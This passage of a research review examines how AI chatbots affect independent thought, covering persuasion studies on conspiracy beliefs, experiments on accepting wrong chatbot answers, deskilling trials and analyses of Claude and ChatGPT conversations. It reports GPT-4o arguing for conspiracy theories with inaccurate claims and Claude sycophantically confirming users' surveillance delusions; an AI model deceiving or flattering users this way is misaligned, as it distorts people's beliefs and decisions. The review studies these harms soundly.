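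Psychologists had often explained conspiracy theories by the needs they meet, such as a wish for certainty or for feeling special, which would make evidence largely useless against them. Earlier attempts to change these beliefs had not worked well. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* found that about half of the attempts it reviewed were priming tasks, such as prompting people to think analytically, and that these tasks mostly had small effects. Costello and colleagues think earlier counter-evidence failed because it was too general to answer each believer's particular reasons. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, doubts that the results overturn the older theories. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, he compared a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people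 hungry, and said that the needs behind it remain. Most participants still believed their theory at the end, though in the first study 27% had dropped below the midpoint of the scale.

The basic result has held up well. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations work even when people think the AI is a human (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*). Members of the original team have also reported reducing belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). A separate group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded that chatbots reduce belief in health-related conspiracy theories even though people recognise them as AI (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

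The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively. One participant's confidence that the government was using chemtrails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after a second that corrected the AI's false claims.

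A simple instruction to use accurate arguments greatly reduced the increase in belief, to 4.6 points, while the AI remained about as effective at arguing against the theories. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

### Being persuaded and thinking for oneself

Independent thought includes revising one's beliefs, so someone who stops believing in chemtrails after learning what the white trails behind aeroplanes are has thought independently. But if false evidence would have persuaded her just as well, she was only lucky that her teacher gave her true evidence.

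Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The accuracy of an AI's claims also had almost no relation to whether people felt it had lied to them. In a typical conversation, the AI made around 37 factual claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them.

Other results suggest that people respond to the quality of an argument. The accuracy requirement weakened the case for false theories, which would not have happened if all arguments were equally persuasive. Large changes of mind were also more common among people who heard the case against a theory, 16% of whom moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. Conversations against conspiracy theories also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote,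 while conversations in favour had little effect on them.

These findings can be reconciled if people judge how strong the evidence would be if it were true, but take its truth on trust. This is reasonable, since readers of an encyclopaedia do the same and no one could learn much otherwise. But it makes the quality of people's conclusions depend heavily on the companies that train the models. A population could reason quite well from what it is told and still be badly wrong, because it has no practical way to check the facts.

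Conversations like these could be good practice in reasoning, since believers have to set out their evidence and respond to specific objections. They could also get people used to having the thinking done for them. The published results don't show which happens, because the researchers measured what people believed afterwards, not whether they had become better or worse at judging later arguments.

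### From one conversation to control of belief

A ten-point shift on one issue falls far short of controlling what somebody believes, but it is large for a few minutes of persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who had talked to humans, depending on the group.

Most of that influence fades. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the later team recontacted its participants in September 2026, typically ten months after they had talked about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. A new test of donations after about four and a half months found no remaining effect from either. The effects of the conspiracy dialogues lasted much better over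 two months. This may be because people keep hearing new arguments about taxes and immigration, while conspiracy believers who have heard a good rebuttal seldom hear new arguments for their theory. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The participants were also willing listeners who had signed up for paid surveys and set aside the time. In the 2025 experiments they could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but most carried on. A campaign, by contrast, has to find people who will spend a quarter of an hour arguing with its chatbot. If it persuades 2% of voters to do so and moves them by 13 points, the average shift across all voters is 0.26 points. An advertisement that reaches 60% of voters and moves them by only one point produces an average shift of 0.6 points, more than twice as much.

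Getting people to agree to debate an AI may become less of an obstacle. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and some campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. People can also encounter a biased writing assistant while answering email, without agreeing to a debate.

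Competition is probably a better protection. In nearly all the experiments, one side spoke unopposed, which is rare in politics. When participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then heard a correction, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the experiment. The new belief was therefore easy to reverse, although the correction also told people that the AI had misled them, a stronger rebuttal than an opponent could usually offer. Rivals with equally persuasive software should largely cancel out each other's influence, unless a government blocks one side or the few companies that build the best models decide which positions the models will argue for.

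Competition also fails if people choose to hear only one side, as Kokotajlo feared followers of ideologies would. In the conspiracy experiments, participants found the AI more collaborative and its arguments stronger when it supported the theory they had picked than when it challenged that theory, and their trust in AI rose more. This is a small hint that people choosing their own assistant might prefer one that agrees with them.

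Such a person would also have many conversations, and the experiments provide very little evidence about the effect of repetition. Suppose that each conversation moves someone ten points, that 40% of this remains a month later, and that the effects add up. With one conversation a month, her view would eventually be about 17 points from where it began just after each conversation and about 7 points away just before the next. With one a day, fading at the same rate, the total shift would exceed 300 points on a 100-point scale. The effects must therefore stop adding up at some point, but it is not known whether that happens after a slight change of opinion or close to total conviction.

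## Experiments on thinking with and without AI help

A chatbot can affect how people think without arguing for anything, if they let it do the thinking for them. Surveys link heavy reliance on AI with weaker critical thinking, but *Borrowed or kept?* points out that this evidence cannot yet show that delegating to AI makes people lose skills. People who dislike hard thinking may use chatbots more, so randomised experiments again provide better evidence.

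Researchers have tested whether people check a chatbot's answers, whether they do worse or give up sooner once it is gone, and whether they learn less when they practise with it. The results on these questions can differ. For example, an accountant who passes on a chatbot's wrong figure may still be able to spot the mistake when she looks.

### Checking a chatbot's answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on checking AI answers, three studies with 1,372 people at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and online. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with very little scrutiny. In surrender, Shaw told Time (2026), "you're just following". They define cognitive offloading more narrowly than most writers do, as delegating part of a task while still thinking about the result.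 For example, a driver is offloading if she follows her satnav but stops when it directs her into a river.

Participants answered seven questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Romero (2026), in *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, gives the classic example. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The answer is 5p, but most people immediately think of 10p, which would make the bat £1.10 and the pair £1.20. Shaw and Nave used reworded questions because many people have already seen the originals.

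In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to use a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each question, made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation. If the bat-and-ball problem had been included, a chatbot instructed to give the wrong answer would have confidently answered 10p.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was faulty.

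The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and those who worked alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Accuracy was 14 points lower with a faulty chatbot than with none, although people consulted it on only 53% of those questions. If the chatbot had no effect on the questions people answered without consulting it, they gave about 27 fewer right answers for every 100 times they did consult it. In most of the other cases where they accepted its wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

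Trusting the chatbot was also not a bad policy overall. Although it was wrong half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51% across all their questions, which was better than working alone. Nobody had told them about the hidden instructions, and they had no particular reason to expect so many errors.

Their confidence is more worrying, because people who feel no doubt have no reason to check. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers, so they had very little sense of when the chatbot had misled them.

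In Shaw and Nave's second study, a limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate but did not clearly change how often they followed the chatbot's mistakes. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been correct. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

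Even these participants accepted more than half of the chatbot's mistakes. They still did worse with a faulty chatbot (46% correct) than with no chatbot (64%). The study combined money with feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped. If the improvement came mostly from feedback, the result is less encouraging, because a person who asks a chatbot to summarise a report seldom finds out what the summary left out.

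Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, but they could not observe what anyone was thinking. A person who thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who just copied the answer.

People also differed a lot. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, while those who scored well on a short reasoning test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, did better when it was wrong. In the second study, about a third of participants used the chatbot once or not at all, and they did about as well as people without one. This is some evidence against the premise that a decline would affect nearly everybody, though it is easier to refuse a chatbot for a few minutes than for a whole career in an office that expects people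 to use one.

Better chatbots would make fewer mistakes than the one in these studies, which should improve people's decisions. Checking their answers would also become less rewarding. A careful user finds a mistake about every ten checks if one answer in ten is wrong, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, she could check every answer for a year and find hardly any. She might sensibly stop checking, and would then get no practice at recognising mistakes.

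### When the chatbot disappears

People who accept a chatbot's wrong answer may still be just as able to find the right one themselves. In Shaw and Nave's second and third studies, the chatbot was unavailable for one question at a random point. Participants with no time limit or reward got that question right 47% and 42% of the time, close to the 46% among people who never had a chatbot. This is only weak evidence that the chatbot left their reasoning intact, because the studies recruited different people and the question sometimes came before participants had used the chatbot much.

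*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of the effects of removing a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments lasting around 15 minutes each. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, then lost access without warning for the last three. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The control group did all 15 problems without help. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

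The table shows how people did on the final three problems, which nobody had help with.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct after using AI | Correct without earlier AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

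The 17-point gap in the first experiment is too large because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the AI group probably contained more people who were bad at fractions. They excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only those who could do basic fractions, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could still get the problems right with GPT-5. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group.

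The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems beforehand and excluding people based on those. It also gave the control group a side panel of worked solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap shrank to six points, or about one fewer correct answer for every six people over three problems. The difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

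The reading experiment used questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It found a larger gap of 13 points and a clear difference in skipping, but it was the smallest of the three experiments and its estimates are the least precise. Together, the experiments provide good evidence that people perform slightly to moderately worse immediately after losing the chatbot. The evidence that they give up sooner is weaker, though Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* puts the effect on motivation in its headline. The article reports that Liu presented the work at a language-modelling conference in October 2026.

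The drop in performance may reflect missed practice rather than lost ability. The control group had just done about a dozen fraction problems by themselves, and people improve at fractions with practice. Those who copied the answers missed that practice, so they may have finished the session no worse at fractions than when they started. The experiments did not include a third group that spent ten minutes on something unrelated, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

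Liu and colleagues found that people who took direct answers from the chatbot scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start, while the control group's score hardly changed. The drop may reflect a loss of skill, but the two sets of problems were different, and practice may have kept the control group's score from falling.

The researchers suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. And people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. Another possibility is that participants, who were paid a flat fee of about $3, may have seen no reason to work harder for the same money once they lost the tool that made the job easy. They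 might persist longer at something they cared about.

### Asking for hints or for answers

How people use a chatbot may matter more than whether they use one. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers got 65% right and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints got 76% right and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

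People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so these results don't show that hints are harmless or that answers do harm. Those who ignored it got 89% right, 12 points more than the control group. Since they didn't use the chatbot, they were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been worse at fractions or less motivated. The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems beforehand, but a test that short and easy could miss a real difference.

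Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, avoided this difficulty by varying the tool. In their field experiment, nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths with one of two versions of GPT-4 or without AI. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had instructions designed to protect learning, and gave hints without revealing the answer.

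During practice, GPT Base raised students' marks by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. The students then took a test without AI. Those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The 17% is relative, so if the students without AI had averaged 60 marks, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Those who had used GPT Tutor matched the students without AI, according to the broadcaster KQED.

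The guardrails therefore removed most of the harm, which supports the view that the damage comes from handing over the work and not from having a chatbot nearby. But the students with the better tool more than doubled their practice marks and gained nothing on the test, so a teacher who saw only their practice work would have been badly misled. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the students who used AI, including the high achievers, were also too optimistic about how much they had learned. Along with the inflated confidence in Shaw and Nave's studies, this is a reason to doubt that people will notice when they have stopped learning. The gap between the practice and test results is also a reason to keep exams that students sit without AI.

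Other research on adults and undergraduates raises similar concerns. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar software library with AI help, but Liu and colleagues list this among studies with small samples. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 randomised trial by André Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse later.

### Trials in which AI help improved learning

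In some trials, students learned more with AI. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to study algebra or statistics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those who got ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than those who got none.

The human tutors' help did not produce a significant gain over no help, but the difference between their help and ChatGPT's was not significant either. The 274 participants were split across three conditions and four subjects, leaving only about 23 in each combination. The safest conclusion is that ChatGPT's explanations were useful, and that the trial could not show whether they were better or worse than a tutor's.

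This is compatible with the results from Turkey. Students still have to solve the problem after reading a hint, but not if they copy a solution. The same model could therefore help or harm students depending on how much of the work it leaves to them. School software can be designed to withhold answers, but students at home may instead use a free chatbot that supplies them.

When people turn to AI during a task may matter too. Time magazine describes an experiment in which people who weren't rushed did worse if they used AI early. They remembered less, narrowed their thinking too soon and stuck to the AI's first way of framing the issue. People who thought the issue through for themselves before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views and gave broader responses. A student writing about rent controls could spend twenty minutes on her own argument before asking a chatbot what she had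 missed, so that she uses it to revise beliefs she has already formed.

### The essay-writing study

The best-known experiment in this field, though one of the least conclusive, is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write short essays using ChatGPT, Google search or no help, while electroencephalography (EEG) sensors on their scalps recorded electrical activity in the brain. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects lingered when they later wrote without ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt", by analogy with borrowing that makes life easier now and harder later.

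Only the study's findings on lingering effects are evidence about lost capacity, and they come from very few people. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants remained in the last session, and not all of them had switched from ChatGPT to writing alone. Even the main comparison had only about 18 people in each group. A study of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is around one standard deviation, roughly twice the largest effect on performance that Liu and colleagues found. When such a small study does report a significant effect, chance has often made the effect look larger than it is.

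The brain measurements are also hard to interpret. In an EEG study, connectivity is roughly how much signals from different parts of the scalp rise and fall together. It is unsurprisingly weaker in people who let software write their essays, because they are doing less, but this doesn't show whether they could still write one unaided. Higher connectivity isn't always better, either, since a practised writer might produce a good essay with less effort than a novice. EEG also allows many comparisons between pairs of sensors and at different frequencies, so some differences will appear by chance unless researchers correct for this carefully.

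Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the MIT team's results can be read more conservatively. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* pointed out that the MIT paper had not been peer reviewed when it first became news. Romero says that the paper never claimed that ChatGPT makes people stupid, though much of the coverage said so. The study's most useful result may be the simplest one, that people who let a chatbot write for them don't remember much of what it wrote. Students who need to know the material have reason to worry about that, whatever the brain-wave recordings show.

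### Skills, knowledge and basic abilities

Several of these findings could be true without AI making anyone less intelligent. In a review for *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish between skills, knowledge and basic cognitive abilities. People improve skills through practice, and PsyPost, a psychology news site, gives flying an aeroplane and solving algebra problems as examples. Its examples of basic abilities are working memory and attention. Knowledge is information that a person has acquired through study or experience and can retrieve from memory. Relying on AI may well reduce people's skills and knowledge, but their basic abilities are much harder to change.

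In brain-training studies, people who practise memory games usually get better at those games but improve very little at anything else. If weeks of deliberate training can't raise working memory much, asking a chatbot to write some emails seems unlikely to lower it much.

The inference is not certain, because a capacity that is hard to raise could still decline with neglect. Extra years of schooling seem to raise intelligence test scores, which suggests that some general abilities respond to long practice, at least in childhood. A generation that let AI do most of its schoolwork might lose part of that benefit. Still, none of the experiments described here found a loss of basic ability. Liu and colleagues tested fractions and reading, Bastani and colleagues tested school maths, and Kosmyna and colleagues measured brain activity during a task, not the ability to do it.

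Independent thought depends on basic abilities, but it consists largely of skills, knowledge and habits, such as knowing what would count against a claim, having enough background to notice that a figure is absurd, and caring enough to look it up. These are easier to damage than basic abilities, and easier to restore. A person could keep an excellent working memory all her life and never learn any of them. The review is therefore no guarantee that people will go on thinking for themselves, but it does give a reason to expect that they could relearn how, since an adult whose memory and attention are intact can still be taught to weigh evidence.

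### From a quarter of an hour to several years

Liu and colleagues warn that if their results hold for longer periods, the effects of daily AI use could be "profound and difficult to reverse". Their experiments ended after three problems, so they can't show whether the effects are hard to reverse. The researchers say they do not know whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

An experiment with a single 15-minute session cannot show whether an effect is harmless or disastrous, because it does not measure how much of the effect persists. Suppose that each session with a chatbot lowers a person's unaided score by six points. If the whole drop wears off overnight, she could use the chatbot for decades without lasting harm. But if 1% of each drop is permanent, she loses 0.06 points per session, which adds up to 15 points after 250 working days with one session a day.

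The effect could also shrink with experience. Some of Shaw and Nave's participants learned to reject more of the chatbot's mistakes within seven questions, once they had money at stake and found out when they were wrong. People who have used chatbots for years may have been embarrassed by mistakes often enough to know roughly when to be careful, or they may have had so many good answers that they have stopped checking.

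The longer studies cover months of use at most or lack random assignment. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions. This is mildly reassuring about effects building up over a university course, though comparing different studies is a weak way to detect them. *PAUSE* also describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and did worse on later supervised tests of what they had retained. The researchers did not choose who used AI, so other changes over those years may explain part of the decline, but supervised tests do measure what students can do by themselves.

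These experiments also share a limit with the phone trials. Almost all the participants learned to read, calculate and argue before chatbots existed. An observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies examines whether experts can lose a skill they already have, but nobody has yet run an experiment on children who have had a capable chatbot since they learned to read.

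## What is observed when people use AI in ordinary life

Experimenters choose the task, the tool and when to take the tool away, but in ordinary life people bring their own problems to a chatbot and decide how far to rely on its answers. Two AI companies have analysed millions of chatbot conversations, and a few hospitals have tracked how well doctors work without AI after getting used to it. This evidence is more realistic than a 15-minute experiment, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

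### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for situational disempowerment, which a person experiences to the extent that her beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not match her values.

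Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest, who talks it over with a chatbot. If she comes away believing that the land is degraded scrub, when endangered species live there, her beliefs are distorted. If she knows about the species but the conversation pressures her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest she really cares about, her value judgement is distorted. If she has the facts and her values straight but is short of time, and the chatbot writes her a comment to the planners that misstates her position, only her action is distorted. All three could also happen in the other direction, if the chatbot turned a supporter of the scheme into an opponent.

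In the last case, she could still write her own comment tomorrow. Sharma and colleagues stress that their definition concerns what happens to people, not their underlying capacities, and that deskilling is not disempowering in itself. A navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS still knows where she is and can go where she wants. Losing a skill is disempowering only if a person needs it to perceive the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on it. By that test, forgetting how to check a factual claim would usually count. The study can therefore help show whether a harm exists and how common it is, but it provides very little evidence about whether people are losing the capacity for independent thought.

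### Rating the conversations

The researchers could seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. A doctor could use that control to disempower the patient, but a good doctor does not.

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, such as requests for help with code, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Other software summarised and grouped the results, so no researcher had to read users' messages. The table gives the rates Anthropic published.

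| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral questions to the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

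To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, making 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable for such a subjective judgement, but it is not enough to establish how often something rare occurs. Suppose that 1,000 of 1.3 million conversations are truly severe, and that Opus finds them all but also wrongly marks one in every 1,000 of the others as severe. About 1,300 of the 2,300 conversations it called severe would then be false alarms. A check of 50 conversations could not detect an error rate that low. The first round of screening helps by removing many harmless conversations before Opus can misjudge them, but in a separate test it also removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

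They also calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would give about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. That figure doesn't measure how many people would be harmed, because one person in a crisis might account for twenty of those conversations, another might ignore what the chatbot told him, and the model will have flagged some by mistake. The calculation also applies a rate measured on Claude to a hypothetical chatbot, whose users might want different things from it.

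### From potential harm to actual harm

The researchers then looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), the user seemed to have done something inconsistent with their values. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

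Dividing these figures by the number of conversations with at least moderate potential gives about one in ten for beliefs and one in fifty for actions. The true shares could be higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have no particular reason to go back and tell it. But the ratings of actual harm were the least well validated, since the researchers refined them on only a handful of examples.

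A bigger problem is that the study has no comparison group. A man who asks Claude whether his girlfriend is manipulating him might otherwise have asked a friend who can't stand her, or strangers on a forum, and come away even more certain. To measure Claude's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with people who took similar problems elsewhere, and follow both groups over time. Sharma and colleagues could only study one conversation at a time. Anthropic describes severe potential as a state in which a user's autonomous judgement is "fundamentally compromised", but researchers can't establish that from a single transcript. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations because Anthropic holds them, although the researchers did publish their rating instructions so that other companies could run the same test.

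The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not themselves harmful but might make harm more likely. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in one in 1,200, severe dependence on it in one in 2,500, and extreme deference, which included calling it "Master", in one in 3,900. Distortion was generally more common where these factors were stronger.

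So far, this pattern counts against the premise that a decline would reach nearly everybody. Most people in the sample were getting help with work or study. But as more people ask chatbots about their marriages and illnesses, more will have the kind of conversation in which these problems arise.

### Flattery and approval

When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, the cause was most often sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy) rather than fabrication. For example, a user would offer a theory about being watched, Claude would reply with something like "CONFIRMED", and the user would build a larger theory from there. People who wanted moral verdicts or ready-made messages also tended to ask for them outright and accept what they got. This looks more like people handing over their judgement to a system that lets them than like manipulation.

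Sharma and colleagues also applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. That share fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who hold a false belief do not realise it is false, so their ratings are not a reliable way to detect this kind of harm.

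A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings might therefore reward the wrong behaviour, as the simulations of training on user feedback suggest. To see whether ordinary training does this, the researchers tested a preference model, which is software that scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model's scores to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Ordinary training did not seem to make the problem worse on these prompts, but it did not correct it either.

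The ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Experiments on sycophancy fill part of this gap. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that discussing a real conflict with a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair the relationship. This is better evidence of cause and effect than any number of transcripts, although people's intentions after a conversation may not last until they next see the other person.

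Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase built up over several months, so the releases are unlikely to explain all of it. Users may have become more comfortable discussing personal matters, or the mix of rated conversations may have changed. For example, if 5 out of 100 rated conversations are worrying and 40 are complaints about simple failures, a better model that cuts those complaints to 10 will raise the worrying share from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects cannot explain the whole increase. Anthropic reports that its newer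 models have become less sycophantic, which makes the trend more puzzling, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause.

### Emotional reliance

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have studied whether people become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic detectors to search over 3 million conversations for signs such as affection or requests for support. They focused on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud and compared extremely heavy users with a random sample.

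Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never set off most of the detectors, but a small number set them off in more than half of their conversations. Most heavy users did not become more emotional in their use over time. A few did, but the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives was the cause. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend. If serious dependence is confined to a few people, it will barely show in an average across all users.

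The same team also ran a randomised trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial, using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a warmer, more engaging voice, and to have personal topics, impersonal topics or no assigned topic.

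By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. For a given amount of use, people who used either voice version reported slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than people who used text, but this advantage faded among heavier users.

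People who used ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is not a randomised result, because participants chose how long to use it, and isolated people may talk to chatbots more. Those who started with less social contact did use it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Longer use was more closely related to a later fall in socialising (−0.22), but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for under half an hour, so the trial is weak evidence about people who spend every evening with it.

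Observations of ordinary use can be misleading, as a comparison with the trial shows. In an early sample of ordinary conversations, most of the detectors were triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When Phang and colleagues assigned voice or text at random, they found no clear sign that voice made conversations more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. Similarly, some of the people who had worrying conversations with Claude were probably in trouble before they opened the app.

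Research on AI companions points in the same general direction, but its data are often weaker. Sharma and colleagues mention an analysis by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) of the top posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Several of these people had started using the AI for practical tasks and had not meant to form a relationship. Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified six kinds of harmful behaviour by the companion chatbot Replika from conversations that users had posted online. Both studies depend on what people choose to share. Two randomised trials of longer use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues (both 2025), found no discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being. People "readily follow" personal advice from AI, according to the title of Luettgau's paper, so the lack of benefit was not because they ignored it.

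People can be attached to a chatbot and still think independently, just as they can argue with those they love. In the Claude data, however, attachment and deference were the two factors most strongly associated with signs of actual harm. A person who fears losing a chatbot companion may find it harder to contradict it.

### Writing and ideas that become more alike

In conversations that risked distorting people's actions, Claude most often wrote a complete script, such as a message to a boyfriend or an answer for a job interview. People seemed to use these scripts nearly word for word. If enough people do this with the same few models, their writing should become more similar. Padmakumar and He (2024) found this effect in writing, and Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found it in creative ideas.

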